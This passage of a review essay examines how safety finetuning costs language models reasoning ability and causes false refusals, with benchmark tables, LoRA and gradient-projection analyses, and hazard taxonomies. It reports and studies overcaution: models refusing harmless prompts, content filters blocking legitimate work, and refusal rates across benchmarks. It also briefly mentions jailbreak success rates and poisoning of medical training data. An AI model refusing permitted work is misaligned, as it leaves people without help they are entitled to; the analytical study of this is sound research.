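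To explain these results, Xue and Mirzasoleiman analyse a much simpler system, a single matrix that maps inputs to outputs. An old task represents reasoning and a new task represents refusal. The two tasks' inputs lie along perpendicular directions. Training starts from the matrix that is ideal for the old task and minimises error on the new task alone.

The new task's inputs also contain a little noise along all the other directions, including the ones that matter for the old task. The correct outputs don't depend on this noise, so full finetuning, if run to the end, reduces the weights on those directions to zero. The matrix then does the new task perfectly, but its error on the old task is at least $C$, the error of a matrix that always outputs zero.

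A LoRA correction of rank $r$ can change only $r$ directions. Suppose that the new task needs $r_{\text{new}}$ of them. If $r$ is smaller, the correction may not be able to represent the new task. If $r$ is larger, training can use the surplus, or overshoot, $s=r-r_{\text{new}}$, to erase parts of the old task. Under some conditions on the strength of the signals, and leaving out a term that vanishes as the noise shrinks, the damage has a limit:

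$$\text{error on the old task}\;\le\; C\cdot\frac{s}{d_{\text{old}}},\qquad d_{\text{old}}=\frac{\lVert\Theta_{\text{old}}\rVert_F^2}{\lVert\Theta_{\text{old}}\rVert_2^2}$$

Here $\Theta_{\text{old}}$ is the ideal matrix for the old task and $d_{\text{old}}$ is its intrinsic dimension. The numerator is the sum of the squared strengths of all the matrix's directions, and the denominator is the squared strength of the strongest one. The dimension is close to 1 when the task relies on one dominant direction and 100 when it is spread evenly over a hundred.

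With an overshoot of one, the limit is 83% of $C$ at a dimension of 1.2, about 6% at 15.5, and less than 1% at 118.5. Xue and Mirzasoleiman ran simulations at these three dimensions. No rank gave good results on both tasks at the lowest dimension, only a narrow range of ranks did at the middle one, and a wide range did at the highest. LoRA should therefore work best when the new behaviour is simple and the ability being preserved is spread over many directions.

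They see safety finetuning of reasoning models as such a case. To test the opposite case, they finetuned Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model that does not reason before answering, and measured its accuracy on three language-understanding tests. LoRA no longer balanced safety and ability well. They attribute this to following instructions being a simpler ability than reasoning, with a lower dimension, so that even a small overshoot destroys more of it. They are guessing about the dimensions, since they measured neither.

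Results on larger instruction-tuned models count against that guess. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained three such models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe responses. It compared LoRA on this data, full finetuning on the same data, and full finetuning on the same data plus 12,000 general examples. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

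| Model and training | Successful jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 40.05% | 70.43 | 71.2 |
| – full finetuning, safety data only | 0.05% | 67.22 | 60.4 |
| – full finetuning, mixed data | 16.25% | 68.84 | 61.4 |
| – LoRA, safety data only | 7.80% | 69.47 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 18.30% | 54.48 | 45.8 |
| – full finetuning, safety data only | 0.05% | 9.34 | 32.6 |
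| – full finetuning, mixed data | 15.30% | 63.41 | 42.0 |
| – LoRA, safety data only | 0.45% | 53.49 | 45.6 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 56.70% | 56.81 | 10.0 |
| – full finetuning, safety data only | 0.00% | 6.25 | 0.4 |
| – full finetuning, mixed data | 29.35% | 55.50 | 14.4 |
| – LoRA, safety data only | 7.15% | 53.36 | 12.6 |

LoRA lowered the Qwen and Llama models' scores by about one point on each ability test and Mistral's MMLU score by about three and a half points. Its advantage over full finetuning also lasted through repeated training. After Mou and colleagues added new types of jailbreak in three rounds, Llama's MMLU score was 53.70 with LoRA, compared with 44.65 after full finetuning by DPO. Much like Xue and Mirzasoleiman, they explain that the LoRA correction interferes little with the original weights because it lies mostly at right angles to the directions in which those weights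 act.

Something other than instruction tuning itself must therefore have caused the failure on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, possibly the model's small size or the settings of that one experiment.

The two explanations of the safety tax are compatible, because limiting how many weights can change and rewriting the training text both keep the model closer to where it started. Xue and Mirzasoleiman left DirectRefusal's unfamiliar text unchanged and lost little because few weights could change. Xie and colleagues let all the weights change, but rewriting the text reduced the loss from 39 points to 9. They also combined the two methods, using QLoRA, a version of LoRA that compresses the original weights to save memory. The reasoning average was then 59.2, slightly above the original model's 57.8, and the safety average was 98.7.

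Their control run is harder to reconcile with Xue and Mirzasoleiman's results, because finetuning with QLoRA on the original DirectRefusal text did not make the model safer. Five of the model's eight scores match the untrained model's to the decimal, so the run seems to have barely changed it. This looks more like a problem with the settings than a limit of LoRA.

### Lost ability or missing answers

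Some of the largest losses seem to come from models not answering, which benchmarks score as zero, the same as a wrong answer. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25. After full finetuning on safety data, Llama scored 9.34 and Mistral 6.25, lower than a model that had only lost knowledge would score. When Mou and colleagues read the responses, they found that these models often refused harmless instructions.

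After DPO on the same kind of data, Llama's MMLU score fell to 11.83, while its MATH-500 score stayed at 45.8 and its programming score dropped by about one point. After full finetuning on the mixed data, its MMLU score rose to 63.41, above the original. Twelve thousand general examples are unlikely to have retaught the model history and medicine, so the model probably still had that knowledge after DPO.

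Refusals may also have lowered the scores of reasoning models. After training on R1-ACT, s1.1-7B scored 4.3 on MMLU-Pro, which is below what random guessing would get on questions with up to ten options. Xie and colleagues found that models trained on fixed refusals kept repeating stock sentences from the training data. They think this is why the models' responses to mathematics problems shared so few words with the original model's. If so, the models were sometimes declining to solve the problems. Users would still be left without answers, but the remedy would be to teach the models when to refuse, not to repair their reasoning.

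Shorter reasoning could explain another part of the drop. Reasoning training raised the MATH500 score of Huang and colleagues' model from 65.2 to 91.6, largely by teaching it to write out long working. Every DirectRefusal example contains only a single line of reasoning, so finetuning on them may have shortened the model's reasoning in mathematics too. One of Huang and colleagues' examples suggests that safety finetuning can have this effect. When asked for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word, the original model reasoned at length and found it, while the version trained on SafeChain reasoned more briefly and wrongly concluded that no such word existed.

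They did not report how long the models thought on the reasoning tests, so the size of this effect is unknown. It can hardly be the whole story, because the score after DirectRefusal, 48.8, was well below the 65.2 of the chat model, which never had the long working. Making the finetuned model write at length before answering, and then scoring it again, would show how much of the ability remained. (The swear-word question also casts doubt on the safety figures, since the automatic judge counted the correct answer as harmful.)

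Limits on output length also distort some scores. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens for thinking and answer together. Before any safety finetuning, s1.1-7B scored 28.7 on MMLU-Pro, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model that does not think at length, scored 57.4. The reasoning model did better on the other three tests, so its low MMLU-Pro score is more likely due to running out of tokens than to lost knowledge. By lowering the score before safety finetuning, such a limit can make the tax look smaller than it is. The limit cannot easily explain the drop on MATH500 from 81.4 to 10.2, since most of the original model's solutions fit within it.

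Another problem is that papers report different scores for the same model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 19.2 on MATH500 in Xie and colleagues' tests and 71.2 in Mou and colleagues'. The 52-point gap probably comes from how the testers prompted the model or recognised its answers.

Even close repetitions of an experiment can give different results. Huang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues each trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal for five passes at the same learning rate. Their GPQA results nearly match, with scores falling from 58.6 to 35.4 in the first study and from 60.1 to 35.4 in the second. On MATH500, however, Huang and colleagues found a 43-point drop, while Xie and colleagues found an 18-point drop.

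How far scores fall also depends on the starting model. In an experiment by Xie and colleagues, finetuning on STAR-1 lowered s1.1-7B's MATH500 score from 81.4 to 54.3. In one by Sun and colleagues, it lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score only from 92.8 to 90.4. Full finetuning on refusals alone reliably lowers scores, but no single experiment shows how much another model's scores would fall.

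### Safety training alongside other training

The worst losses come from a final stage that contains only safety examples. Huang and colleagues call their procedure a simplification of the one DeepSeek described for R1. In the passage they quote, DeepSeek describes a second round of reinforcement learning that aimed at helpfulness and harmlessness while also refining the model's reasoning, so training still rewarded useful work. OpenAI's reward for GPT-5 does this too, because it multiplies helpfulness by compliance with policy and so gives a bare refusal little credit.

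Safety training also doesn't have to come last. Latif and colleagues measured Olmo 3, whose makers released versions from every stage of training. Most of the improvement in safety came with supervised finetuning, the first stage after pretraining. On SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, the 7-billion-parameter model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time after pretraining. After supervised finetuning, the figure was 3.0% for the ordinary version and 8.9% for the reasoning version. DPO then raised both figures, and reinforcement learning brought them to 3.9% and 7.6%.

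The loss of general ability from safety finetuning is hard to measure because each training stage teaches several things at once. Comparing scores before and after a stage mixes the loss from teaching refusals with the gains from everything else. To separate them, a developer would have to train a second model on the same data without the safety examples. Bianchi and colleagues made this kind of comparison and found that LLaMA's scores hardly changed, but their study was small and did not test long reasoning.

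Mou and colleagues found that mixing general data into the safety data doesn't always preserve ability. It restored Llama's MMLU score but barely helped Qwen in mathematics, and it left all three models much easier to jailbreak than training on safety data alone. When they compared three general datasets under full finetuning, the one that preserved the most ability also brought the smallest safety gain.

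Sun and colleagues tackle the conflict inside each training step. They train on safety and reasoning tasks together by reinforcement learning and compute two gradients, $g_s$ for safety and $g_r$ for reasoning. A gradient here is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the model worse at the task, and the update steps the opposite way. For a small step of size $\eta$, adding the safety update changes the reasoning loss in proportion to an inner product:

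$$\text{tax of one step}\approx-\eta\,\langle g_s,g_r\rangle$$

If the two gradients broadly agree, the inner product is positive and the safety update does no harm to reasoning. If they conflict, Sun and colleagues subtract from $g_s$ exactly the part that points against $g_r$:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s-\frac{\min(0,\langle g_s,g_r\rangle)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

The corrected safety gradient is perpendicular to the reasoning gradient. The method also favours reasoning examples that conflict least with the safety gradient, so the correction removes less of the safety gradient. The guarantee covers only the first-order effect of each step, so smaller errors can still build up over many steps.

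The comparison also includes two standard algorithms, PPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO scores each response against others to the same prompt. Both algorithms used a single reward, given for safe responses. The figures are averages over two mathematics tests, two programming tests and MMLU.

| DeepSeek-R1 model | Before | PPO | GRPO | SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.94 | 44.09 | 44.21 | 47.39 |
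| 7 billion | 65.50 | 62.10 | 61.75 | 64.82 |
| 14 billion | 73.35 | 72.21 | 72.49 | 73.84 |

Huang and colleagues tested only supervised finetuning and left open whether their finding would hold for reinforcement learning. It does in these runs, but the losses are between about 1 and 4 points. Losses from the other safety methods in the comparison ranged from 0 to 9 points. The 9-point loss also came from a reinforcement learning method, so the choice of algorithm alone does not determine the size of the loss.

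Sun and colleagues say that their method eliminates the loss of general ability from safety finetuning. The average scores come close to supporting this, but scores on some individual tests dropped. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.76 to 33.73, and the 14-billion-parameter model lost 3 points on MMLU. When they applied the method to the full 671-billion-parameter R1, using 15,000 examples, its MMLU score fell from 86.63 to 85.29. That loss is small, but MMLU tests knowledge, so it provides little evidence about long reasoning.

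Other recent methods have had similar results. Latif and colleagues trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, on 30 prompts, with a penalty that keeps the weights close to their starting values. The model became safer and largely kept its accuracy on 200 mathematics problems, but this was a single case study. *ReSI* (2026) describes a method that left GPQA scores unchanged or higher for three of four models, while the fourth, Ministral, lost more in reasoning and knowledge. All four got slightly worse at following instructions, by 1.3 to 2.1 points, though each comparison rests on one run.

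*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends measuring safety and utility together and warns against assuming that a loss of utility is unavoidable. The experiments support this warning, since the average loss is usually a few points or less when the correction is restricted or the training still includes reasoning tasks, although the score on a single test can drop by more.

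## False refusals and other losses that ability tests miss

Ability tests contain few questions that sound dangerous, so they can miss a model that refuses harmless questions about medicines, crime or computer security.

### What counts as a false refusal

A false refusal occurs when a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a programmer's question about stopping a program. It contains the word "kill" and could be misread as a question about killing a snake. Refusing to explain how to kill a person, by contrast, is justified because the answer could help someone do it.

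Many requests fall between these two. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) defines over-refusal as giving no helpful response when a safe and plausible one exists. One of its examples is a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. A thief could use the answer too, but a general answer would tell him little he doesn't already know.

Questions about dangerous doses are harder because both a parent and someone who means to do harm might ask how much of a painkiller would poison a toddler. A cautious but useful answer would give the recommended limit, describe the signs of an overdose and tell the parent to call a poison centre. This answer leaves out the toxic dose, but it is not a refusal. An answer of "I don't know" is an abstention, which reflects a lack of knowledge rather than a judgement about harm.

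*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) sorted responses into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. A partial refusal might warn that killing time at the airport is unsafe and then suggest ways to pass the time. A response that only offers alternatives, such as decorating a piñata instead of smashing it, counts as a full refusal. Most refusals are easier to recognise. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that models refused explicitly about 90% of the time and gave an explanation before the refusal in only about 3% of cases.

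### Test sets and current rates

XSTest has 250 safe prompts, 25 in each of ten categories such as figures of speech, video games and definitions. Another 200 prompts change a few words to make the request unsafe, which exposes models that answer everything. In 2023, Llama 2's largest chat model fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Without the instructions that its developer, Meta, recommended placing before each conversation, the figures fell to 14% and 15.6%, so finetuning caused only some of these refusals. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%, mostly questions about the private details of fictional characters.

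OR-Bench is much larger, with 80,000 prompts. Cui and colleagues had one language model write harmful requests and rewrite them as harmless ones, then had three others vote on whether the results were safe. They also made a hard set of about 1,000 prompts that several leading models had refused. Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.89). Newer models usually refused fewer harmless prompts than their predecessors, so the correlation describes the models of the time rather than a fixed trade-off.

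Some of the "false" refusals on the hard set may be justified. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote could still be harmful. In a collection of 80,000, that would be up to about 1,450 prompts, more than the whole hard set contains. Models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts, so selecting the hard set by refusal would tend to pick them out.

Older test sets no longer separate current models well. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 5,914 harmless prompts from public collections and found the classic sets close to saturated. Developers also report very low refusal rates on their own tests. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of harmless requests, with a margin of error of 0.09 percentage points. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment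 and safety*, a commentary on a later card, gives 0.23% for Opus 4.5 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5.

Specialised tests give far less uniform results. In *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), the refusal rates of 19 models ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% on the same 141 requests for help with protein design. The requests come in sets of three that differ mainly in the target, which might be a human protein, a protein from a tuberculosis bacterium or a bacterial toxin. *RefusalBench* measures how well a model tells the levels of risk apart using Youden's J, the refusal rate on risky requests minus the rate on harmless ones. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. A model that refuses 94.6% of all the requests must refuse at least 84% of the harmless third, so its J can't be above about 0.16. Even a high J doesn't prove good judgement, since a protein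 that binds to a toxin could be the start of an antidote.

Results for a single model can differ just as much between tests. Claude Opus 5 refused none of 1,490 requests about laboratory protocols in *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), but it refused 64% of the items in *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate environments in text. Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7.1% of the requests in *BenchBench-Protocol*, and Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, refused 41% of the items in *GlobeBench*.

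A separate filter, rather than safety finetuning, probably caused the GlobeBench refusals. In the Claude models, 99.4% of refusals included a notice that the request had triggered restrictions on cyber content. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a filter of this kind. A small detector checks the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes suspicious conversations to a second model, which can block them. The filter deliberately covers work that could serve attack or defence, and verified defenders can apply for an exemption. Anthropic turned these safeguards off for the card's capability tests, so the scores come from a model that most customers cannot use for the same work.

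Filters can also react to irrelevant features of a request. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) tested models on choices between a sure reward and a gamble. On one task, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure reward did. Anyone who tests a model through a company's service measures the filter and the finetuning together.

### How finetuning produces false refusals

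Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, trace false refusals to repetitive training data. The harmful requests in safety datasets vary widely, but the responses mostly reuse a few phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I can't". In the most repetitive of the three datasets they examined, 4.8% of two-word sequences in the responses were distinct, compared with 20.5% in ordinary instruction data. A model can lower its training loss quickly by memorising the stock phrases and producing them whenever a request roughly resembles the harmful ones.

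Researchers finetuned Llama-3.2-1B on mixtures with different shares of safety data. The model's false refusal rate on XSTest was 63% with no safety examples, 84% when they made up 40% of the data, and 97% with only safety examples.

They also looked for a change inside the model. As a network processes a text, each layer adds its result to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Liu and colleagues recorded these numbers at the last token of each prompt and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which they varied most. They then compared one of these directions, $\mathbf{v}$, with the same direction in the model trained without safety data:

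$$\cos\theta=\left|\langle \mathbf{v}_{\text{model}},\mathbf{v}_{\text{reference}}\rangle\right|$$

A value of 1 means the direction is unchanged. The value fell to 0.85 at 40% safety data and 0.75 at 100%, so safety training altered the model's internal representations as false refusals increased.

This evidence doesn't prove that safety training causes false refusals. The test's false refusal rate was 63% even for a model that saw no safety examples, so much of what it measures must have another source. Safety examples also replaced ordinary ones in the training mixture, so the increase in false refusals could partly come from the model having less practice at answering.

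Liu and colleagues' proposed remedy doesn't establish the cause either. Their training loss subtracts the share of all variation that lies along the few strongest directions, so training increases that share. The abstract describes the opposite, a penalty on concentrated variation, which Liu and colleagues blame for false refusals. The method raised the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the model answered from 51% to 86%, but this improvement can't confirm an explanation that the formula contradicts. The model's MMLU score stayed at 42%, so a general knowledge test would have shown none of the improvement.

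*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) provides stronger evidence that stock refusal phrases contribute to exaggerated caution. Kim and Kim took 256 of Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples, whose tendency to cause exaggerated caution was already known, and edited only the responses. Some versions kept the stock refusal, and others kept only the reasons against the request. The models also trained on 1,024 ordinary instructions, and all training settings were identical.

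| Safety responses used in training | Llama-3.1-8B: safe prompts answered | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful prompts answered | Mistral-7B: safe prompts answered | Mistral-7B: harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39% | 2% | 49% | 0% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 2% | 56% | 1% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 6% | 75% | 6% |
| Reasons that name the harmful act | 80% | 5% | 83% | 8% |

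The safe prompts come from XSTest and the harmful ones from MaliciousInstruct. Removing one formulaic sentence nearly doubled the share of harmless questions that the Llama model answered, but also led to a few more harmful answers. The model's average on six ability tests was 54.1 with the sentence and 53.3 without it, so those tests did not reveal the change in refusals.

The wording of harmful requests also contributes to false refusals. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, note that most of the words in such a request are harmless. A training example might begin "Explain the steps to" and ask how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents. A model trained to refuse it may learn to associate refusing with that opening phrase, cabinets and documents, as well as with theft.

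Researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful training requests without the harmful intent, for example by asking how to open a cabinet and retrieve documents legally. A Llama 3 model without safety training refused 3.6% of the rewritten requests. It refused all of them after finetuning on refusals alone, and 71% after finetuning on refusals mixed with ordinary instructions. The 71% figure is more informative, because the model trained on refusals alone refused nearly everything. When the researchers rephrased the requests to be less like the training examples, the refusal rate of the model trained on the mixture fell to as low as 45%. This would be expected if the model had learned to associate the harmless words in those examples with refusal.

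Training the model to answer the rewritten requests reduced false refusals far more than training it on general instructions. The model refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems after training with about 22,000 general examples, but 1% after training with 248 rewritten requests instead. However, its harmful answers on SORRY-Bench rose from 1.4% to 8.0%, and it still refused 59% of OR-Bench's hard prompts, compared with 17% before any safety training.

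### Rare harm and frequent mistakes

A small false refusal rate can affect many people, because harmless requests greatly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and that a model refuses 99% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful, and the model refuses 99 of them. It also refuses 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones. With $p$ for the harmful share, $h$ for the refusal rate on harmful requests and $f$ for the rate on harmless ones, the share of refusals that are false is

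$$\frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p)+hp}=\frac{1{,}998}{1{,}998+99}\approx 95\%$$

Most refusals would be justified only if $f$ were below about 0.1%. Opus 4.1 was slightly under that in Anthropic's test, refusing 0.08% of harmless requests and responding safely to 98.76% of harmful ones. If every safe response to a harmful request counts as a refusal, about 45% of its refusals would be false. The proportion in real traffic could be quite different, since the share of harmful requests is an assumption and test prompts are not a sample of what people ask.

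The 95% figure doesn't show that the model refuses too much, because that depends on how serious the prevented harm is. In the example, the model turns away about 20 harmless users for each harmful request it stops. That is much easier to justify when it prevents help with a biological weapon than when it prevents someone from reading a crude insult.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

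OpenAI's safe-completion training, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, was meant to reduce this loss. Yuan and colleagues explain that OpenAI's earlier policy on illicit behaviour restricted requests that came too close to seeking advice on wrongdoing. The newer policy instead restricts responses that would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. A user who asks how car thieves work can now get a broad overview of common methods, but not detailed instructions. If the user states a harmful aim, the model should still refuse, even if the information is general.

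Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, also compared responses to prompts about illicit behaviour from the two models that differed only in their safety training. They rated 90% of the newer-style responses safe, compared with 87% for refusal training. They found the newer response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the older one in 30%, and the rest were ties. The remaining failures were also milder, as clearly unsafe responses fell by a third. Comparing GPT-5 with the older o3 gave similar results, but those models differ in many other ways.

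These results are weaker evidence about false refusals than they seem. A language model graded helpfulness from 1 to 4, giving a bare refusal 1, general safety advice 2 and useful alternatives 3. The largest gain, more than a point, was on malicious prompts, where the best possible response is a more helpful refusal. The gain on harmless prompts was small, though statistically significant.

Some legitimate users may also get less information than before. GPT-5 withheld the figures that o3 had supplied for the technically worded pyrotechnics question, and instead offered safety standards and a checklist for suppliers. A licensed fireworks technician would find that more useful than a bare "no", but it is still a full refusal under XSTest's rules. *ALTSTEER* (2026) acknowledges this. Its method doesn't try to change which requests the model refuses, only to make the refusals more constructive.

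### Less varied outputs

Preference training can also make a model's outputs less varied, which follows from the exact solution to its objective. Suppose that a user asks for a name for a bakery and that the reference model gives ten equally good names a 10% chance each. Labellers slightly favour one of them, choosing it over any other in 55% of comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry model, that preference amounts to a reward only 0.2 higher. With $\beta=0.1$, training multiplies the odds of that name by $e^{0.2/0.1}\approx 7.4$, so its probability becomes

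$$\frac{7.4}{7.4+9}\approx 45\%$$

If labellers chose the name 62% of the time, its probability would be about 94%. A mild average preference can thus lead a model to use the same name almost every time, even though many users would have preferred another. Real training doesn't reach the exact solution, so the calculation shows the direction of the effect but not its size in any particular model.

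Ability tests would hardly detect a loss of variety in a model's answers. For example, pass@1 gives eight identical correct solutions the same score as eight different ones. Accuracy scores also don't measure calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right.

### Refused questions about health and law

A model that refuses a question about health or law withholds information that the user may need. Llama 2, with its recommended instructions, fully refused 10 of XSTest's 25 requests for definitions, a category that includes questions a worried parent could ask, such as "What is LSD?" and "What is suicide?". Explaining one's role may not prevent a refusal. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models, which an organisation can run on its own computers, refused more often when the prompt invoked legal authority.

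A lower refusal rate doesn't mean that users are better informed. In XSTest, Röttger and colleagues count any direct attempt to answer as full compliance, even if it is inaccurate. If a patient asks whether vitamin C can replace chemotherapy, a refusal tells her nothing, but a confident "yes" could kill her and would still count as full compliance.

Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 health questions, answers 72 correctly and gets 8 wrong. After a change in training, it refuses none, answers 75 correctly and gets 25 wrong. The false refusals are gone and three more people get a correct answer, but 17 more get a false one. Leaving refusals out doesn't solve the problem, because accuracy would then fall from 90% to 75% even though more people got correct answers. GlobeBench has a similar problem with real data. Opus 5.5 scores about 26% and Opus 5 about 16% when refusals count as failures, but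 both score between 44% and 45% on the items they answered. The two models answered different items, so neither comparison shows which knows more.

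## Kinds of information harm, and which of them refusal can reach

A language model can harm a patient who asks about vitamin C by giving her a false answer. It can also write an article against the measles vaccine that harms people who may never have used the model. Refusing to write the article would prevent that harm, but refusing to answer the patient would leave her no better informed.

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, sorted 21 risks into six areas. Information hazards arise when a model reveals or correctly infers true, sensitive information, and misinformation harms when it gives false or misleading information. Disinformation, which is false content created to mislead, falls under malicious uses, along with scams and malware. *The AI risk repository* (2024) describes a later version of the taxonomy, in which misinformation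 harms arise "without malicious intent of the user".

These distinctions lead to three kinds of information harm:

| Kind | Is the content true? | What the user wants | Who is usually harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answer | No | The truth | The user |
| Disinformation on request | No, or it misleads | Content that will mislead others | Its readers |
| Disclosure of private facts | Yes | Often the private facts, but sometimes something else | The person whom the facts concern |

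As an example of a false answer, Weidinger and colleagues imagine a user who suddenly has a headache, feels faint and sees double. The model's answer attributes the symptoms to a hangover, but they are symptoms of an aneurysm and need emergency treatment. Weidinger and colleagues argue that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people are more likely to rely on it.

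Disclosure of private facts is only one of the information hazards Weidinger and colleagues describe, which also include disclosure of trade secrets or military secrets and a truthful reply to someone who asks for the most reliable way to kill themselves. Refusal can prevent a disclosure when the user openly asks for it, such as a private person's home address. But a model can also reveal personal details that nobody asked for. Weidinger and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 0.1% of the texts GPT-2 generated were word-for-word copies of its training data, some of them with personal information. Removing personal data before training would prevent this, but it wouldn't stop a model from inferring someone's religion or income from the way they write.

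### Hard cases

A satirical article can be entirely false and mislead nobody. For example, a model might write an article about a minister who wants to tax sneezing. The article is harmless on a comedy site, but it becomes disinformation if someone removes the site's name and circulates the same text as news.

A persuasive essay with selective facts can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. For example, a user might ask for an essay against the measles vaccine that lists its real side effects and leaves out the dangers of measles. Weidinger and colleagues note that omitting critical information can also create harmful false beliefs, so the essay could well be disinformation. A campaign that sent it to parents would deceive them, but a student who used it to argue one side of a debate would deceive nobody, because the other side would supply the missing facts.

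Some answers were true when the model was trained but have since gone out of date. If a model names a president who has left office, the answer is now false, even though the model didn't make it up. Refusing all questions about politics would prevent this error, but it would also withhold far too many correct answers. Updating the model or having it look up the answer would be better.

A user may also ask the model to confirm a false claim. If the patient has read that vitamin C cures cancer and asks whether that is right, "yes" is a false answer. It may also be sycophancy, which means pleasing the user instead of being accurate. If a supplement seller wants a confirmation to print on the packaging, the same "yes" is disinformation on request. The model should correct the claim in both cases, so it doesn't need to work out who is asking.

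Finally, an honest user can receive someone else's deliberate falsehood. The review *Generative AI and health misinformation* describes attacks in which someone plants manipulated material in the data used to train medical models. A patient who later asks a question gets a false answer, and refusal can't prevent this because nobody has asked the model for disinformation.

### What the hazard lists cover

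Developers train and test refusals against lists of hazards, so a harm missing from the lists is likely to get less attention. No standard list existed in 2023, when Meta introduced Llama Guard, a model that classifies prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. *Llama Guard* (2023) offered its own sample list. Later lists differ mostly in how they treat falsehood.

*Do-Not-Answer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a test set of 939 questions based on Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy. It includes only questions that a responsible model should not simply answer, partly because it is easy to tell whether a model has declined, and it acknowledges that this may bias the selection. A safe response can refuse, dispute the question's premise or give general advice with a disclaimer. *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024) lists the six types of response that Wang, Li and colleagues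 distinguish. One type is abstention, in which the model says it lacks the knowledge to answer accurately. None of the six indicates whether an answer is correct.

Response lengths in the same study suggest that early commercial models handled private facts and risky advice differently. When asked for personal information, GPT-4 averaged 34 words and Claude 28, which was usually enough for a blunt refusal. On medical, legal and financial questions, GPT-4 averaged 108 words and Claude 288, and both tended to give explanations. An explanation can be wrong, so training a model to refuse gives little protection on these questions.

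*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) released more than 330,000 question-answer pairs that crowdworkers labelled under 14 harm categories. One category covers misinformation, but only about ethics, laws and safety. The questions came from people trying to provoke a model rather than learn from it. Crowdworkers ranked helpfulness separately, and accuracy counted mainly towards that ranking. In the paper's example, detailed and accurate instructions for making methamphetamine are both helpful and extremely harmful.

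*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from MLCommons, an industry association, with 12 hazard categories and 1,000 official test prompts for each. The prompts represent malicious or vulnerable users. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* describes a later classifier whose 14 categories are based on the MLCommons list.

| List | False answers | Disinformation on request | Private facts |
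|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 155 questions on misinformation, including requests for advice | 40 questions | 112 questions about individuals |
| Ji and colleagues | Only on ethics, laws and safety | No separate category | Separate category |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Defamation, and advice without a disclaimer, whether true or false | No separate category | Separate category |
| Meta | Defamation, errors about voting, and specialised advice, whether true or false | No separate category | Separate category |

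The same answer can be acceptable under one of the two newest lists and a violation under the other. Suppose a voter asks when the polls close. Under AILuminate's rules, the correct time without a disclaimer is a violation, and a wrong time with a disclaimer is acceptable, because graders must ignore accuracy in specialised advice. Under Llama Guard 4's elections category, the wrong time is the violation. Checking for a disclaimer is much easier than checking a fact, but a voter who is given the wrong time may miss the vote despite the disclaimer.

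The rules on medical advice depend less on truth than the rules on voting do. Llama Guard 4's category for specialised advice covers medical advice whether it is true or false, so both a correct and a false answer to the vitamin C question fall under it. Neither list clearly covers the newspaper-style article against the measles vaccine, because both forbid calling a dangerous thing safe, and the article calls a safe vaccine dangerous. If the article told parents what to do, it could count as medical advice, but AILuminate's rules would then accept it with a disclaimer at the end.

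Such classifiers can work well on the hazards on their lists. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Llama Guard 3, whose 13 categories included defamation and elections, reduced violations by 65% on average across Meta's benchmarks. That average covers too many hazards to be a good measure of performance on false statements. Developers' own policies, such as OpenAI's specifications for GPT-5, also cover privacy.

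### What "harmless" meant to crowdworkers

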